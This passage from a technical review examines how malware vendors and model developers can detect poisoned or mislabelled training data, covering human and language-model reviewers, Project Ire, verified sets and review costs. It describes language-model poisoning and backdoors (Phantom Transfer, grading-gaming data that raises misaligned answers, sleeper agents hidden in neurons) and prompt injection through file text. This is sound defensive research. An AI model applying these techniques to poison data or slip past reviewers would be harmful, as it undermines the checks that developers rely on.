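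The best rule depends on what the vendor does with suspect files. If it deletes them all, losing 8,300 good files out of a million may be acceptable, but losing 90,000 is much worse. However, the two-reviewer rule leaves about 1,600 flipped labels in the data. An attack that needs only 250 poisoned examples, like the language-model backdoors of Souly and colleagues, could easily survive that review.

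If the attacker had flipped only 250 labels, the two reviewers would miss about 40, which might be too few for the attack to work. But the 210 they caught would be mixed in with about 8,300 false flags.

The figures would probably be worse for malware. In the game by Aonzo and colleagues, experts misjudged an average of 1.7 of the 11 malicious files and 2.3 of the 9 harmless ones, which is a recall of about 85% and a false-flag rate of about 26%. If a million files were labeled "benign" and 10,000 were really malware, an expert with those rates would catch about 8,500 of the 10,000 and wrongly flag about 250,000 harmless files. Experts would probably do better on ordinary files, because the researchers deliberately included some difficult ones and players lost points for looking at more evidence.

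### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The two-reviewer calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, but the same file often misleads both. More than 60% of the experts in the malware game got the same 3 of the 20 files wrong. One was a component of a popular video game, and games often hide their code as malware does. Another was a harmless keyboard-shortcut tool, which has to intercept keystrokes and so resembles a program that steals passwords. The third was malware that infects other files, and its report may have shown both harmless and malicious behaviour.

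At least 70% of the experts were right about each of the other 17 files. A majority vote of all 38 experts would therefore have been right on 17 of 20 files, or 85%, against about 80% for a single expert. If their mistakes had been independent and every file equally hard, a majority of 38 would almost never have been wrong. Adding reviewers can cancel out individual mistakes but can't correct one that most reviewers share, and an attacker has good reason to choose files that mislead most people.

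Shared mistakes can undo much of the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose half of the 90,000 false flags in the earlier calculation fall on confusing examples that every reviewer would flag, and the rest are independent mistakes. Two reviewers would then both wrongly flag about 47,000 examples instead of 8,300. If they still caught 8,400 flipped labels, precision would be about 15% instead of 50%.

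Reviewers also copy one another when they can see earlier votes. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* includes simulations in which each vote sometimes repeated the one before it. The paper's formulas for accuracy still worked well when reviewers differed in ability, but they were sensitive to this copying. The paper recommends hiding earlier votes or, failing that, requiring a larger winning margin. Hiding votes doesn't help when the file itself is misleading. In that case, the vendor needs reviewers who use different evidence, such as one who studies what the program does and another who checks the developer's digital signature.

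The vendor also can't rely on reviewers to say which files need a second opinion. After the game, the players reported how many files they had been unsure about. About half of the experts had mislabeled more files than they reported being unsure about, so they had felt sure about at least some of the files they got wrong.

### Confirming labels that software has flagged

Because people review labels slowly, a vendor will usually have software choose which ones they check. Northcutt and colleagues tried this in 2021 on ten well-known collections of images, text and audio. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then had five paid workers from an online marketplace review each example they were shown. The workers saw every flagged example from most collections and a random sample from two very large ones.

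On average across the ten collections, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as wrong. The rate ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. For CIFAR-10 it was 20% (54 of 275), so a vendor that deleted everything the software flagged would have removed about four good CIFAR-10 images for every bad one.

The researchers used "confirmed" loosely. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, even when the workers didn't agree on another answer. Of the 54 confirmed errors in CIFAR-10, 32 had no majority for any answer, and only 18 had a majority for the software's alternative label.

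The workers saw the current label and the software's suggestion in random order, without knowing which was which. This kept them from simply approving the current label, but the suggestion could still mislead them. For example, one picture of a camel spider was labelled "tick", and workers accepted the software's suggestion of "scorpion", which is also wrong. Experts, who spent about 13 times as long on each picture, were more likely to say that neither label fitted.

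The experts also checked ImageNet pictures that the software had not flagged. They judged 16% of these to be mislabelled, compared with 41% of the flagged pictures. But the software had flagged only about 11% of the collection, so roughly three quarters of the wrong labels were on unflagged pictures. Many of those pictures showed more than one kind of object, so no single label could be fully right. The vendor should still have people review some unflagged files, since an attacker may have chosen label flips that the software would not flag.

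### Building a verified set

Some defences need people to individually confirm only a small group of examples, called a verified set, rather than review the whole training set. The defences use this set to find poison elsewhere or to repair a trained model. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens to five such defences when a few poisoned examples get into the verified set.

| Defence and measure | Set entirely clean | Bad examples added | Result afterwards |
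|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.1% |
| MNTD, which detects backdoored models: AUROC | 0.999 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors: attack success rate | 12.6% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors: attack success rate | 18.8% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7% |
| MW-Net, which trains on wrong labels: accuracy | 91.2% | 20 of 100 | 81.8% |

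A single bad image made the frequency detector useless, but the other defences weakened less abruptly. Neural Cleanse still reduced the attack success rate from 97.4%, its level with no defence, and MW-Net kept accuracy well above the 70.0% the model reached without it.

Human review may not make a verified set clean enough for the most sensitive of these defences. Suppose a tenth of the data carries a backdoor with changed labels, and one reviewer approves images with the average error rates from the CIFAR-10 study. About 1.3% of the approved images would still be poisoned, so a set of 100 would have only a 27% chance of containing none. If the vendor accepts only images that two independent reviewers both approve, the chance rises to about 85%. This is the opposite of the rule that gives high precision when deleting files, because one missed poison in a verified set can do serious harm,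 while rejecting a good image does almost none.

Even two reviewers would help little against clean-label poisoning, because each misses most of it. The researchers developed software that selects a clean set instead, by looking for examples whose labels a model predicts poorly after training on the rest. It picked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with no poisoned ones under each of the 12 attacks they tried, but it failed when half of the data was poisoned. They tested it only on images. For the harmless half of its verified set, a malware-detection vendor could also use files that come directly from software makers and have valid digital signatures.

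## Using software and language models as second reviewers

Software can review far more files than people can, but a second reviewer is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose a vendor tests its reviewers by planting 100 wrong labels among its files, and its analysts find 80 of them. Program A also finds 80, but only 2 of the 20 that the analysts missed. Program B finds only 50, including 15 of the 20 that the analysts missed. Adding A raises the total from 80 to 82, while adding B raises it to 95, even though A has much higher recall.

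Two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes when they look at the same evidence or learned from the same labels. A second decompiler can provide different evidence about the same program. Decompilers turn a finished program back into approximate, readable code, and each fills the gaps differently. Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, ran 50 harmless and 50 malicious programs through two decompilers and had five inexpensive language models classify the results. For some programs, switching decompilers changed the verdict. Seeing both versions raised four models' F1 scores by 3.6 to 13.9 percentage points over the better single version. The fifth model scored slightly lower with both (78.0% against 79.5%). Most of the gain came from detecting malware that one version had obscured.

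They also tried showing a model both versions only when its two separate verdicts disagreed. This never beat showing both every time, partly because two verdicts can agree and still be wrong. A vendor that sends only disputed files for further review will miss those errors. The test was small, though, and its malware came from well-known families that the models may have seen in training.

### Running the file in a sandbox

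A sandbox is an isolated machine on which a vendor can run a suspect program and record what it does. *MARS* (Choi, 2026), a study of language models in malware analysis, describes a sandbox in which software restores a virtual machine to a clean state and runs the program for 60 seconds. The software logs the processes the program starts, the files and system settings it changes, and its attempts to reach a simulated internet.

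Recording an app's behaviour in a sandbox should help against label spoofing, because it provides different evidence from an antivirus signature. If the attacker's alteration doesn't affect what the app does, the sandbox will record the same behaviour as for the genuine app.

A sandbox is better at showing that a file is malicious than that it is harmless. If a program encrypts the user's documents and demands money, the vendor can be fairly sure it is malicious. But a program that does nothing for 60 seconds may be waiting for a date, a command from its operator, or a machine that doesn't look like a test environment. Choi's software therefore records a missing or failed run as "unavailable" and doesn't count it as evidence of good behaviour. Choi added sandbox records for only 20 selected files, too few to show how much they improve verdicts.

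### A second detector trained on other data

In the earlier example of a simple detector that measures only how much of a file is compressed, one flipped label, on the malicious file that scored 70, moved the cutoff from 50 to 75. A second detector trained on the same files would have the same cutoff and would confirm the wrong label. If the vendor instead trained the second detector on files from another source, where the harmless ones score up to 35 and the malicious ones start at 65, its cutoff would be 50. It would then classify the file that scored 70 as malicious, contradicting the label.

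A vendor can train two such detectors on its own data by splitting the data by source. It trains one on files labelled by VirusTotal's engines and the other on files from its own analysts and from software makers, then uses each to check the other's labels. Poison in one source can't affect the detector trained on the other. The random split in confident learning lacks this protection because it can put some of the attacker's files in every part. Dey and Islam's results on images also suggest that this separation helps, since label checks worked far better with a model that had never seen the poisoned labels.

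However, a second source may be small or unusual. The invented vendor with 10,000 files has only 200 from its own analysts to train the second detector to recognize malware. The two sources also contain different kinds of programs, so the detectors will disagree about many files that nobody has tampered with. And two sources that both depend on antivirus engines may not be independent, since engines copy one another.

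The second model can be very simple. Choi trained one on five facts about each file: the type of processor it runs on, its size, how random its contents look, whether it is packed (compressed to hide its code) and whether it has a digital signature. The model correctly classified 91.2% of 1,195 Windows and Linux programs.

### Language models on plain label errors

Choi gave the same 1,195 programs to six language models, which received text and other details extracted from each file but no record of it running. When the models classified the programs directly, their accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 96.2%, so the five-fact model did about as well as a typical language model. One reason is that the collection was easy to sort. Among the Windows programs, 88% of the 32-bit ones were malicious, compared with 14% of the 64-bit ones, so a model could score well without analyzing what any program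 does.

The language models did use more than those five facts. On the 300 files about which the simple model was least certain, it was right 71% of the time, while the language models were right 84% to 94% of the time. Selecting the files this way was bound to lower the simple model's score, but the results also show that the language models could correct many of its mistakes.

They also made different mistakes. On Windows programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 99.3% of the malware but flagged 18.5% of the harmless files. Gemma4-31B flagged 1.7% of the harmless files but caught 76.7% of the malware. A vendor looking for malware labelled "benign" would probably want Gemini for a small batch of suspicious files and Gemma for a large collection in which nearly every label is right.

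The strongest argument for using software is that it finds ordinary label errors quickly. On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal received 9,981 Apple programs that it had never seen before. Its Code Insight software extracted the most informative parts of each program and had Google's Gemini model analyse them in a single call, without seeing any antivirus verdicts. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that Code Insight called 164 of the programs malicious, while at least one antivirus engine flagged 67. The comparison exposed 30 false detections by Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft corrected by the end of the month. If a vendor had labelled the programs that day and counted any with at least one flag as malicious, it would have trained on all 30 errors, nearly half of the 67 programs it labelled malicious.

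Code Insight also identified malware that no engine had flagged, including one program that three engines first flagged nine days later. But many of the nearly 100 programs that only Code Insight flagged were adware, game cheats or piracy tools, whose correct label is debatable. One was a harmless component of a decompiler. Quintero and colleagues don't report how many of the roughly 9,800 programs that Code Insight did not flag were malware, so its recall is unknown.

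Language models are also fairly consistent. When Efe and Raina repeated each test five times, the F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.3 points. Their models were small, and some of Choi's were already old, so the best models available by late 2026 would probably do better on the same files.

### Project Ire

Project Ire, which Microsoft announced in August 2025, is a language-model agent that reverse-engineers programs. It chooses which analysis tools to use, reads their output and decides what to examine next. It first identifies the file type and maps the paths execution can take through the code. Then it examines the important functions, using several decompilers, a sandbox that analyses memory and a search of technical documentation. It adds each finding to an evidence log. Before it gives a verdict, it can use a validator that checks the claims in its report against the log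 and draws on statements from Microsoft's malware experts.

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two tests. The first test used Windows drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public list of drivers that attackers have used, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that no other automated system at Microsoft could classify and that were waiting for expert review. These files were all newer than the training data of Ire's language models, so the models could not have memorised them.

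The last column applies the precision formula to a collection in which only 1% of the files are malicious.

| Test | Recall | False-flag rate | Reported precision | Precision with 1% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 83% | 2% | 98% | 30% |
| Hard files | 26% | 4% | 89% | 6% |

The reported precision is so high partly because the tests contained so much malware. Microsoft's figures imply that a little over half of the files in each test were malicious. If 1% of the files labelled "benign" in a training set were really malware, most of Ire's flags would be wrong, even at the error rates from the easier test.

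The low recall on hard files also makes a "benign" verdict weak evidence that such a file is harmless. Judging by the figures, about 2,200 of the files were malicious, and Ire caught fewer than 600 of them. It labeled the other 1,600 or so benign, along with about 1,700 harmless files, so a file it labeled benign was about as likely to be malware as not. An agent with these error rates is more useful for confirming malware among files already under suspicion than for clearing files or checking a whole training set.

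The experts in Aonzo and colleagues' malware game had about the same recall as Ire had on drivers, but they wrongly flagged far more of the harmless files. The experts and Ire were tested on different files, so the comparison doesn't show that Ire is better than an expert. There is some evidence that Ire and experts make different mistakes. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* reports that, according to Mike Walker of Microsoft, Ire contradicted a human expert in several cases and turned out to be right.

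In June 2026, Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* described a further success, on a variant of malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Only 1 of 72 antivirus engines flagged the file on 28 May, and 7 of 70 did a week later. Ire classified it as malicious in one run, using only the decompiled code. The malware installs itself and starts again at the user's next login, so a one-minute sandbox run might have recorded little more than the installation.

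Error rates can't be estimated from one file, and Microsoft has not replaced the 2025 figures in later accounts of the project. Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, still gives the driver results and says that Ire "will ship" as Binary Analyzer within the organisation behind Microsoft Defender. Google has a comparable agent that, according to Google Cloud, can reverse-engineer a whole file and cite the decompiled code. Google Threat Intelligence's *Agentic General Availability (GA), now accessible from Private Scanning reports* (2026) dates the agent's general release to February 2026.

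### Phantom Transfer

Reviewing a language model's fine-tuning data one response at a time works badly if every poisoned response is acceptable on its own.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on sets of short answers to everyday requests. The answers were harmless and contained no obvious reference to the attacker's target, yet models trained on them came to favour it. The four main targets were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. The researchers asked each trained model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

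The researchers compared six main treatments of the data, including random deletion as a control. In the basic setting, the defender is looking for poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target, while in the informed setting the defender knows both. The table shows the range of catch rates across the four targets and the average attack success rate after training on the remaining data.

| Treatment | Setting | Poisoned answers flagged | Attack success, GPT-4.1 | Attack success, GPT-4.1 mini |
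|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% at random | Control | 10% | 57% | 60% |
| Compare word frequencies | Basic | 4–5% | 56% | 63% |
| Compare word frequencies | Informed | 4–5% | 60% | 61% |
| Language-model judge | Basic | 0.1–1.2% | 59% | 54% |
| Language-model judge | Informed | 1–6% | 52% | 50% |
| Rewrite every answer | Either | Not applicable | 39% | 33% |

The word-frequency check looks for words that are unusually common compared with a reference collection. In the informed setting, the reference was a clean version of the same dataset, but the check still mostly picked up incidental features such as code formatting.

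In the basic setting, the judge, GPT-5.1-mini, read 1,000 answers, listed suspicious themes and removed the answers that matched them. In the informed setting, it received a full description of the attack, including the target, and found some real traces of it. One answer in the UK set, for example, said "bin liners" where an American would say "trash bags". These traces were a small part of the poison. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of clean answers and the basic word check flagged 3.6%, and neither could tell poisoned answers from clean ones.

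Having another model rewrite every answer helped most. Compared with random deletion, it lowered the attack's average success rate by about a third for GPT-4.1 and by nearly half for GPT-4.1 mini. That is more than the "marginal reductions" the paper describes, but the defence is not reliable, since the attack's success rate for the United Kingdom on GPT-4.1 mini rose from 36% to 52%. Each result is based on only 50 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

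In these tests, every answer in the training set was poisoned. Filters that look for an unusual minority had no clean majority for comparison, which may be why SPECTRE and three similar filters also failed. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned answers for the same four targets stopped only the Stalin attack. The attack is demanding to carry out, because its strength depended on the poisoned share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000. A developer is therefore most exposed when it takes a whole dataset from one supplier. Draganov and colleagues did not test human reviewers, and a stronger judge than GPT-5.1-mini might find more.

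### Data that looks harmless until someone adds clean data

Clarke and colleagues showed in their digit experiment that a developer can't confirm that a new batch of data is safe by training a test model on that batch alone. They found the same problem with harmful behaviour in a language model.

Each poisoned example paired an instruction to game the grading of a task with an answer that did so. After training on 970 of them, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned (harmful or ill-intentioned) answers to 7% of unrelated questions asked under the same instruction, compared with 4% before this training, so the batch seemed almost harmless. The researchers then trained the original model on a different set of 970 examples. Only 20% of these were poisoned, and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction. This time, the model gave misaligned answers to 16% of the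 questions asked under the instruction to game the grading. Under the normal instruction the rate stayed below 5%, so an ordinary test of the finished model could also have missed the change.

Clarke and colleagues offer the same explanation as for the digits: the clean examples show the task without the special instruction, so the model links the bad behaviour to the instruction. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

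*L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*n_p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n_c*)),

where *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. In an experiment with the same numbers of examples, a backdoor that made the model answer in German went from never working to working 72% of the time. The formula doesn't cover everything, since a very large amount of poison sometimes worked without clean data.

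The developer should therefore test a new batch mixed with the data it will train on, especially the data most similar to the batch. In the misalignment experiment, replacing the matching clean answers with general instructions lowered the rate from 16% to 10%, and replacing them with maths problems lowered it to 6%. The 16% rate occurred only under the special instruction. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data, but they have not tested this. The study used only small language models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown the effect in large ones.

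### When the reviewer is wrong or compromised

Reviewing software can repeat one mistake on every similar file in the collection, whereas a tired analyst may mislabel only a few. If the software also changes labels automatically, the next detector trained on those labels learns the mistake and may later confirm it. The software should therefore be allowed to flag or quarantine a file, but not to relabel or delete it without other evidence.

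Having a model check its own work helps less than using a different reviewer. Choi warns that a first and second pass may make correlated errors when both use the same model family and much of the same evidence. Ire's validator has an advantage because it draws on statements from experts. In one report, Ire described a function as a possible defence against analysis, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported.

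An attacker can also try to influence a language model through text inside the file. The LOTUSLITE variant contains the name of a known hacking group in plain text, and Microsoft points out that such a string can bias a model's verdict. Choi's software tells the model to treat all text from the file as untrusted data and to ignore any instructions in it. It also replaces most filenames with neutral ones. These precautions are sensible but can't guarantee that the model ignores the text.

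In Choi's study, none of the six models gave a usable answer for eleven malicious files, in most cases because the extracted evidence was extremely long. A vendor should count such files as unreviewed, because software that treats a failed review as "no problem found" would put them in the training set.

A compromised reviewer is harder to notice. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker can hide a harmful behaviour in a capable model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, and that frontier agents can detect the edits. A reviewer altered like this could judge ordinary files correctly but wrongly approve the attacker's, so its average accuracy would look normal. The vendor can reduce the risk by using reviewers from different suppliers and checking that nobody has altered the models it runs itself.

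A vendor often can't inspect the neurons of a model that another company hosts, or even keep using the same version. During Choi's study, a provider withdrew two models, but Choi could still analyse their saved answers. A vendor should save each of the model's verdicts with the date, the model's name and the evidence it was given, so that the vendor can find the affected labels if the model later proves unreliable.

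### Testing the reviewer with seeded errors

Vendors can test a software reviewer with hidden test files, as they test people:

1. Choose confirmed files that are newer than the reviewer's training data. Match the harmless and malicious ones on simple features such as size and processor type, so that the reviewer can't rely on the shortcuts in Choi's collection.
2. Give some of the files wrong labels. Keep random flips, flips between similar-looking programs and spoofed labels in separate groups.
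3. Put them through the ordinary review process, and keep a private list so that none of them enters the training set.
4. Calculate recall for each group, the false-flag rate on correctly labelled files, and the share of the first reviewer's misses that the software catches.

Suppose the vendor plants 200 wrong labels, and its analysts miss 40 of them. The software catches 160 of the 200, a recall of 80%. If the software's mistakes were independent of the analysts', it would catch about 32 of the 40 they missed. If it catches only 10 of those 40, it and the analysts are making many of the same mistakes, and the vendor should look for a reviewer that uses different evidence.

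The vendor can also submit the same file twice, with and without its current label visible, or under two different names. If the verdict changes, something other than the program is affecting it. The vendor needs to repeat these tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

A reviewer that catches the errors a vendor seeded may still miss other kinds. Draganov and colleagues tested language-model judges on five older attacks as a check, and the judges caught every poisoned example, although they had been told about the attack in four of the five cases. Against Phantom Transfer, a judge that had been told about the attack caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples. Seeded errors are also unlikely to expose a compromised reviewer, because they would have to contain the attacker's trigger.

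## Working out what the checks cost as data grows

A vendor that knows how many errors its reviewers catch still has to work out how much reviewing it can afford. The basic cost of human review is

review cost = *N* × *s* × *j* × *m* × *w*,

where *N* is the number of files, *s* is the share reviewed, *j* is the average number of judgments per file, *m* is the minutes per judgment and *w* is the wage per minute. If a second person looks only at the files that the first one flagged, *j* may be about 1.1 instead of 2.

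Review leads to other costs, and they don't all grow at the same rate.

| Cost | What the vendor pays for | Growth with the number of files |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Source register, instructions, test files | Roughly fixed |
| First review | Files reviewed × judgments × minutes × wage | In line with the data if the share is fixed |
| Settling flags | Flagged files × minutes × wage | In line with the data |
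| Computing | Scoring files or running them in a sandbox | In line with the data, or faster if files are compared in pairs |
| Retraining | Training runs × cost per run | In line with the data, or faster if the model grows too |
| Delay | Days waited × loss per day | None if reviewers keep up; otherwise the backlog keeps growing |
| Clean data lost | Good files deleted × their value for training | In line with the data |

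A random sample is the main exception for the first review. It can stay at about 300 files if the attacker has to poison 1% of the data, but it has to grow with the data if 250 poisoned files are enough for a dataset of any size.

Comparing every file with every other takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 files and 5 billion for 100,000, although faster search methods avoid most of them. The computing needed for retraining can grow just as steeply, because it is roughly proportional to the model's parameters times the training tokens. Developers of language models often enlarge the model along with the data, as Souly and colleagues did. If both grow tenfold, retraining takes about 100 times as much computing.

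### How many files arrive

The security company McAfee once reported 300,000 new files a day. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the company's products detected an average of 500,000 new malicious files a day in the twelve months to October 2025, up 7% on the year before. The 2026 average was 522,000, according to CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026).

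Other counts are lower, partly because they measure different things. AV-TEST's *Malware* gives over 450,000 a day, including unwanted programs that are not strictly malicious. Aonzo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a typical antivirus company collects over 350,000 suspicious programs a day, some of which turn out to be harmless. Kaspersky's 522,000 covers only files its systems have already judged malicious, so a vendor would also have to check the harmless half of its training set.

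### How long an analyst needs

Estimates of the time per file differ by a factor of more than 1,000. At the low end, Aonzo and colleagues cite earlier research finding that professional analysts often classify a file in under 30 seconds. The experts in their own malware game averaged 29 minutes for 20 files, or about a minute and a half each, and misclassified a fifth of them.

In *GView*, Zaharia, Mutu and colleagues (2024) timed security researchers on 100 Windows programs, half of them malicious. With a sandbox, junior researchers took 9.5 minutes per file and senior ones 7.8, but the sandbox itself ran for about 7.5 of those minutes. Juniors therefore spent about two minutes reading the results, and seniors about 20 seconds. They flagged no harmless programs but caught only 64% to 74% of the malware. With GView, a viewing tool that Zaharia's team had built, the time per file fell to 2.7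 minutes for juniors and half a minute for seniors.

Full analysis takes far longer. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) gives an average of ten hours for previously unseen malware, and reports that some files take days or weeks. The ten-hour figure dates back to at least 2013, and its basis is unclear. *Unveiling Zeus* (Mohaisen and Alrawi, 2013) says that a new sample can take experts more than ten hours, but doesn't describe any measurement. *MOTIF* also notes that an analyst may not need a full analysis to name the malware's family, and deciding whether a file is malicious is usually easier still.

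Precise figures may be impossible to get. *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) calls precise timing impossible because the time depends on the analyst's skill, whether they have seen something similar, and how much detail they want. Its estimates could be off by a day.

Ten minutes is therefore an assumption, but a reasonable one for an audit. If a label is wrong, it has already misled someone, and an analyst who looks for only 30 seconds may repeat the mistake. The table shows how many analysts a vendor needs on duty each day to review 1% of new files once, if each analyst works eight hours.

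| Time per file | 300,000 files a day | 522,000 files a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 minutes | 9 | 16 |
| 10 minutes | about 62 | 109 |
| 10 hours | 3,750 | 6,525 |

Files also arrive at weekends, so if analysts work five days a week, the vendor has to employ about 152 of them to have 109 on duty every day.

Reviewing 5,220 files a day for ten minutes each costs $43,500 a day, or about $16 million a year, assuming a rate of $50 an hour including overheads. The vendor can't easily find cheaper reviewers. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021) say in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* that malware labelling requires highly skilled workers and that online marketplaces for small tasks can't supply them. Northcutt and colleagues could use such a marketplace because their workers were judging mostly everyday images, text and sounds.

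### The price of automated review

A language model can check every new file for less than people charge to check 1% of them. Choi estimated that direct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $3.39 per 1,000 files, based on prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The model received a median of 6,474 tokens of extracted evidence per file, not the whole program.

Agents that investigate a file in several steps cost more. *MARD* (2026), a study of Android malware, reports that a team of agents costs under $0.10 per app when cheap models do most of the reading. In *Moirae* (2026), another Android study, average token use ranged from 372,000 for ransomware in one collection to 835,000 for text-message malware in another. The table applies these figures to 522,000 files a day. The *Moirae* estimate uses a price of $0.30 per million for all tokens, which makes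 it slightly too low because output tokens cost more.

| Reviewer | Cost per file | Cost per day for every file |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one call | $0.0034 | about $1,770 |
| *MARD* agents | under $0.10 | under $52,200 |
| *Moirae* agents | $0.11–$0.25 | about $58,000–$131,000 |
| Analyst, ten minutes | $8.33 | about $4.35 million |

The assumed token price is realistic for a cheap model. *MalTotal* (2026), a study of malicious code in public software repositories, used 1,255 million tokens for about $338, or 27 cents per million. A stronger model may cost much more. Even at ten times the price, though, the single-call review would cost $17,700 a day, well below the $43,500 for the human sample.

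Token prices don't include the computing needed to prepare the evidence. If every file spends one minute in a sandbox, the vendor needs about 360 sandboxes running continuously. Zaharia and colleagues reported 7.5 minutes per file, which would require about 2,700 sandboxes.

### Who settles the flags

When the model's answer differs from a label, a person often has to decide which is right, and this can cost far more than the tokens. In Choi's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 0.7% of the Windows malware. At that rate, it would miss about 3,650 of Kaspersky's 522,000 daily malicious files, and each miss would flag a correct label for review. At ten minutes each, these reviews would take 76 analysts and cost about $30,000 a day, 17 times the token bill.

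The harmless files are a bigger problem. Gemini flagged 18.5% of the harmless Windows programs. At that rate, if the vendor also takes in 522,000 harmless files a day, it would get about 97,000 false flags a day, enough work for 2,000 analysts. Gemma4-31B, with a false-flag rate of 1.7%, would reduce that to 185 analysts but would miss more malware. The choice of model therefore affects the cost mainly through the mistakes the model makes. These rates come from one fairly easy collection. Newer models may do better, but disputed files may need more than ten minutes each.

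### Retraining and waiting

If the vendor finds poison after training, it has to pay for another training run, which may be affordable for an ordinary detector. In Dey and Islam's image experiments, nearly all of the computing went into retraining rather than the class-average audit.

Retraining a large language model can be prohibitively expensive. An undated article on CISO2CISO quotes Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft, who put the cost of training GPT-3 once at about $16 million. GPT-3 is an old model, so that figure is a poor guide to current prices. In the same article, a researcher at the security company F-Secure says that with large amounts of data and many attacks, retraining isn't feasible and the models never get fixed. The vendor would first have to find all the bad examples, then retrain a version from before the attack.

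Waiting for better labels costs little in wages but leaves the detector out of date. In their paper on evaluating classifiers, Joyce and colleagues say that antivirus labels can take almost a year to stabilise, and conclude that no malware collection can be both up to date and fully confirmed. A vendor that waits a year before training on a file gets a steadier label, but meanwhile its detector isn't trained on the newest malware.

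A small staff shortage can also turn into a long delay. Suppose the vendor needs to review 5,220 files a day, but its 100 analysts on duty can review only 4,800. The backlog grows by 420 files a day. After a month, a new file waits between two and three days, and after a year it waits about a month. The vendor then has to hire more analysts, review a smaller share of files or train on unreviewed ones.

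### Clean data and enough data

A vendor that excludes doubtful files spends less on review but has less data to train on. Tim Culpan wrote in The Japan Times (2022) that companies need clean data to stay safe, but insisting on it means training with fewer examples than open sources could provide. Even the largest security companies, he wrote, can collect and categorise only a limited amount of malware themselves.

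If the invented vendor with 10,000 files drops every source that outsiders can add files to, it keeps only 1,000 files, 200 of them from its own analysts. Even a little outside data may be unsafe. Culpan cites a 2021 demonstration by Cheng Shin-ming and Tseng Ming-huei in which poisoning less than 0.7% of the data let backdoored code bypass the defence completely. In a set of 10,000 files, that is fewer than 70 files.

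The trade-off is less strict than Culpan suggests in a column that predates most of the evidence in this area. A vendor can keep outside data and check some of it, and each extra file usually adds less value as the collection grows.

### What a defence costs when there is no attack

The accuracy a model loses to a defence is hard to plan for, because researchers usually measure the loss on a poisoned model. Most of a vendor's models may never have been poisoned, and the defence could affect those differently.

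In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this difference for defences that repair a trained image classifier. For each poisoned model, they trained a twin with the same settings but at most ten poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor. They then ran the same defence on both models. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

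The table shows results for five defences against a standard backdoor on CIFAR-10, averaged over eleven training runs. A negative loss means accuracy rose.

| Defence | Loss on the poisoned model, in points | Loss on the twin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: further training on clean data | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Fine-pruning: removing part of the network, then fine-tuning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| ANP: switching off selected neurons | 6.50 | 2.49 |
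| SAU: unlearning the backdoor | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU: another unlearning method | 3.85 | 5.70 |

The usual figure can therefore be too high or too low for a model without a backdoor. Fine-pruning appears not to reduce the poisoned model's accuracy but lowers the twin's by about a point. ANP appears to reduce accuracy much less on the twin, but its settings were chosen using the attack success rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. When the settings were chosen without that rate, the twin lost 6.44 points.

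If a model has a probability *p* of containing a backdoor, the expected loss is

(1 − *p*) × (loss on the twin) + *p* × (loss on the poisoned model).

With *p* = 1%, SAU loses 2.69 points on average, almost twice the 1.39 that a conventional test would show. A vendor that runs such a defence on every model as a precaution takes this loss whether or not there has been an attack.

Xu and colleagues also found that some defences seemed to preserve accuracy because the models were badly trained to begin with. BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of tests, includes 16 attacks. For three of them, its settings should have lowered the learning rate during training but didn't, which left the models less accurate than they should have been. Fine-tuning then improved these models, which hid the accuracy lost to the defence. For one of the three attacks, WaNet, three related defences appeared to raise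 the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers corrected the setting, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. Of the 48 defence papers they read in full, two relied mainly on the affected results to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy.

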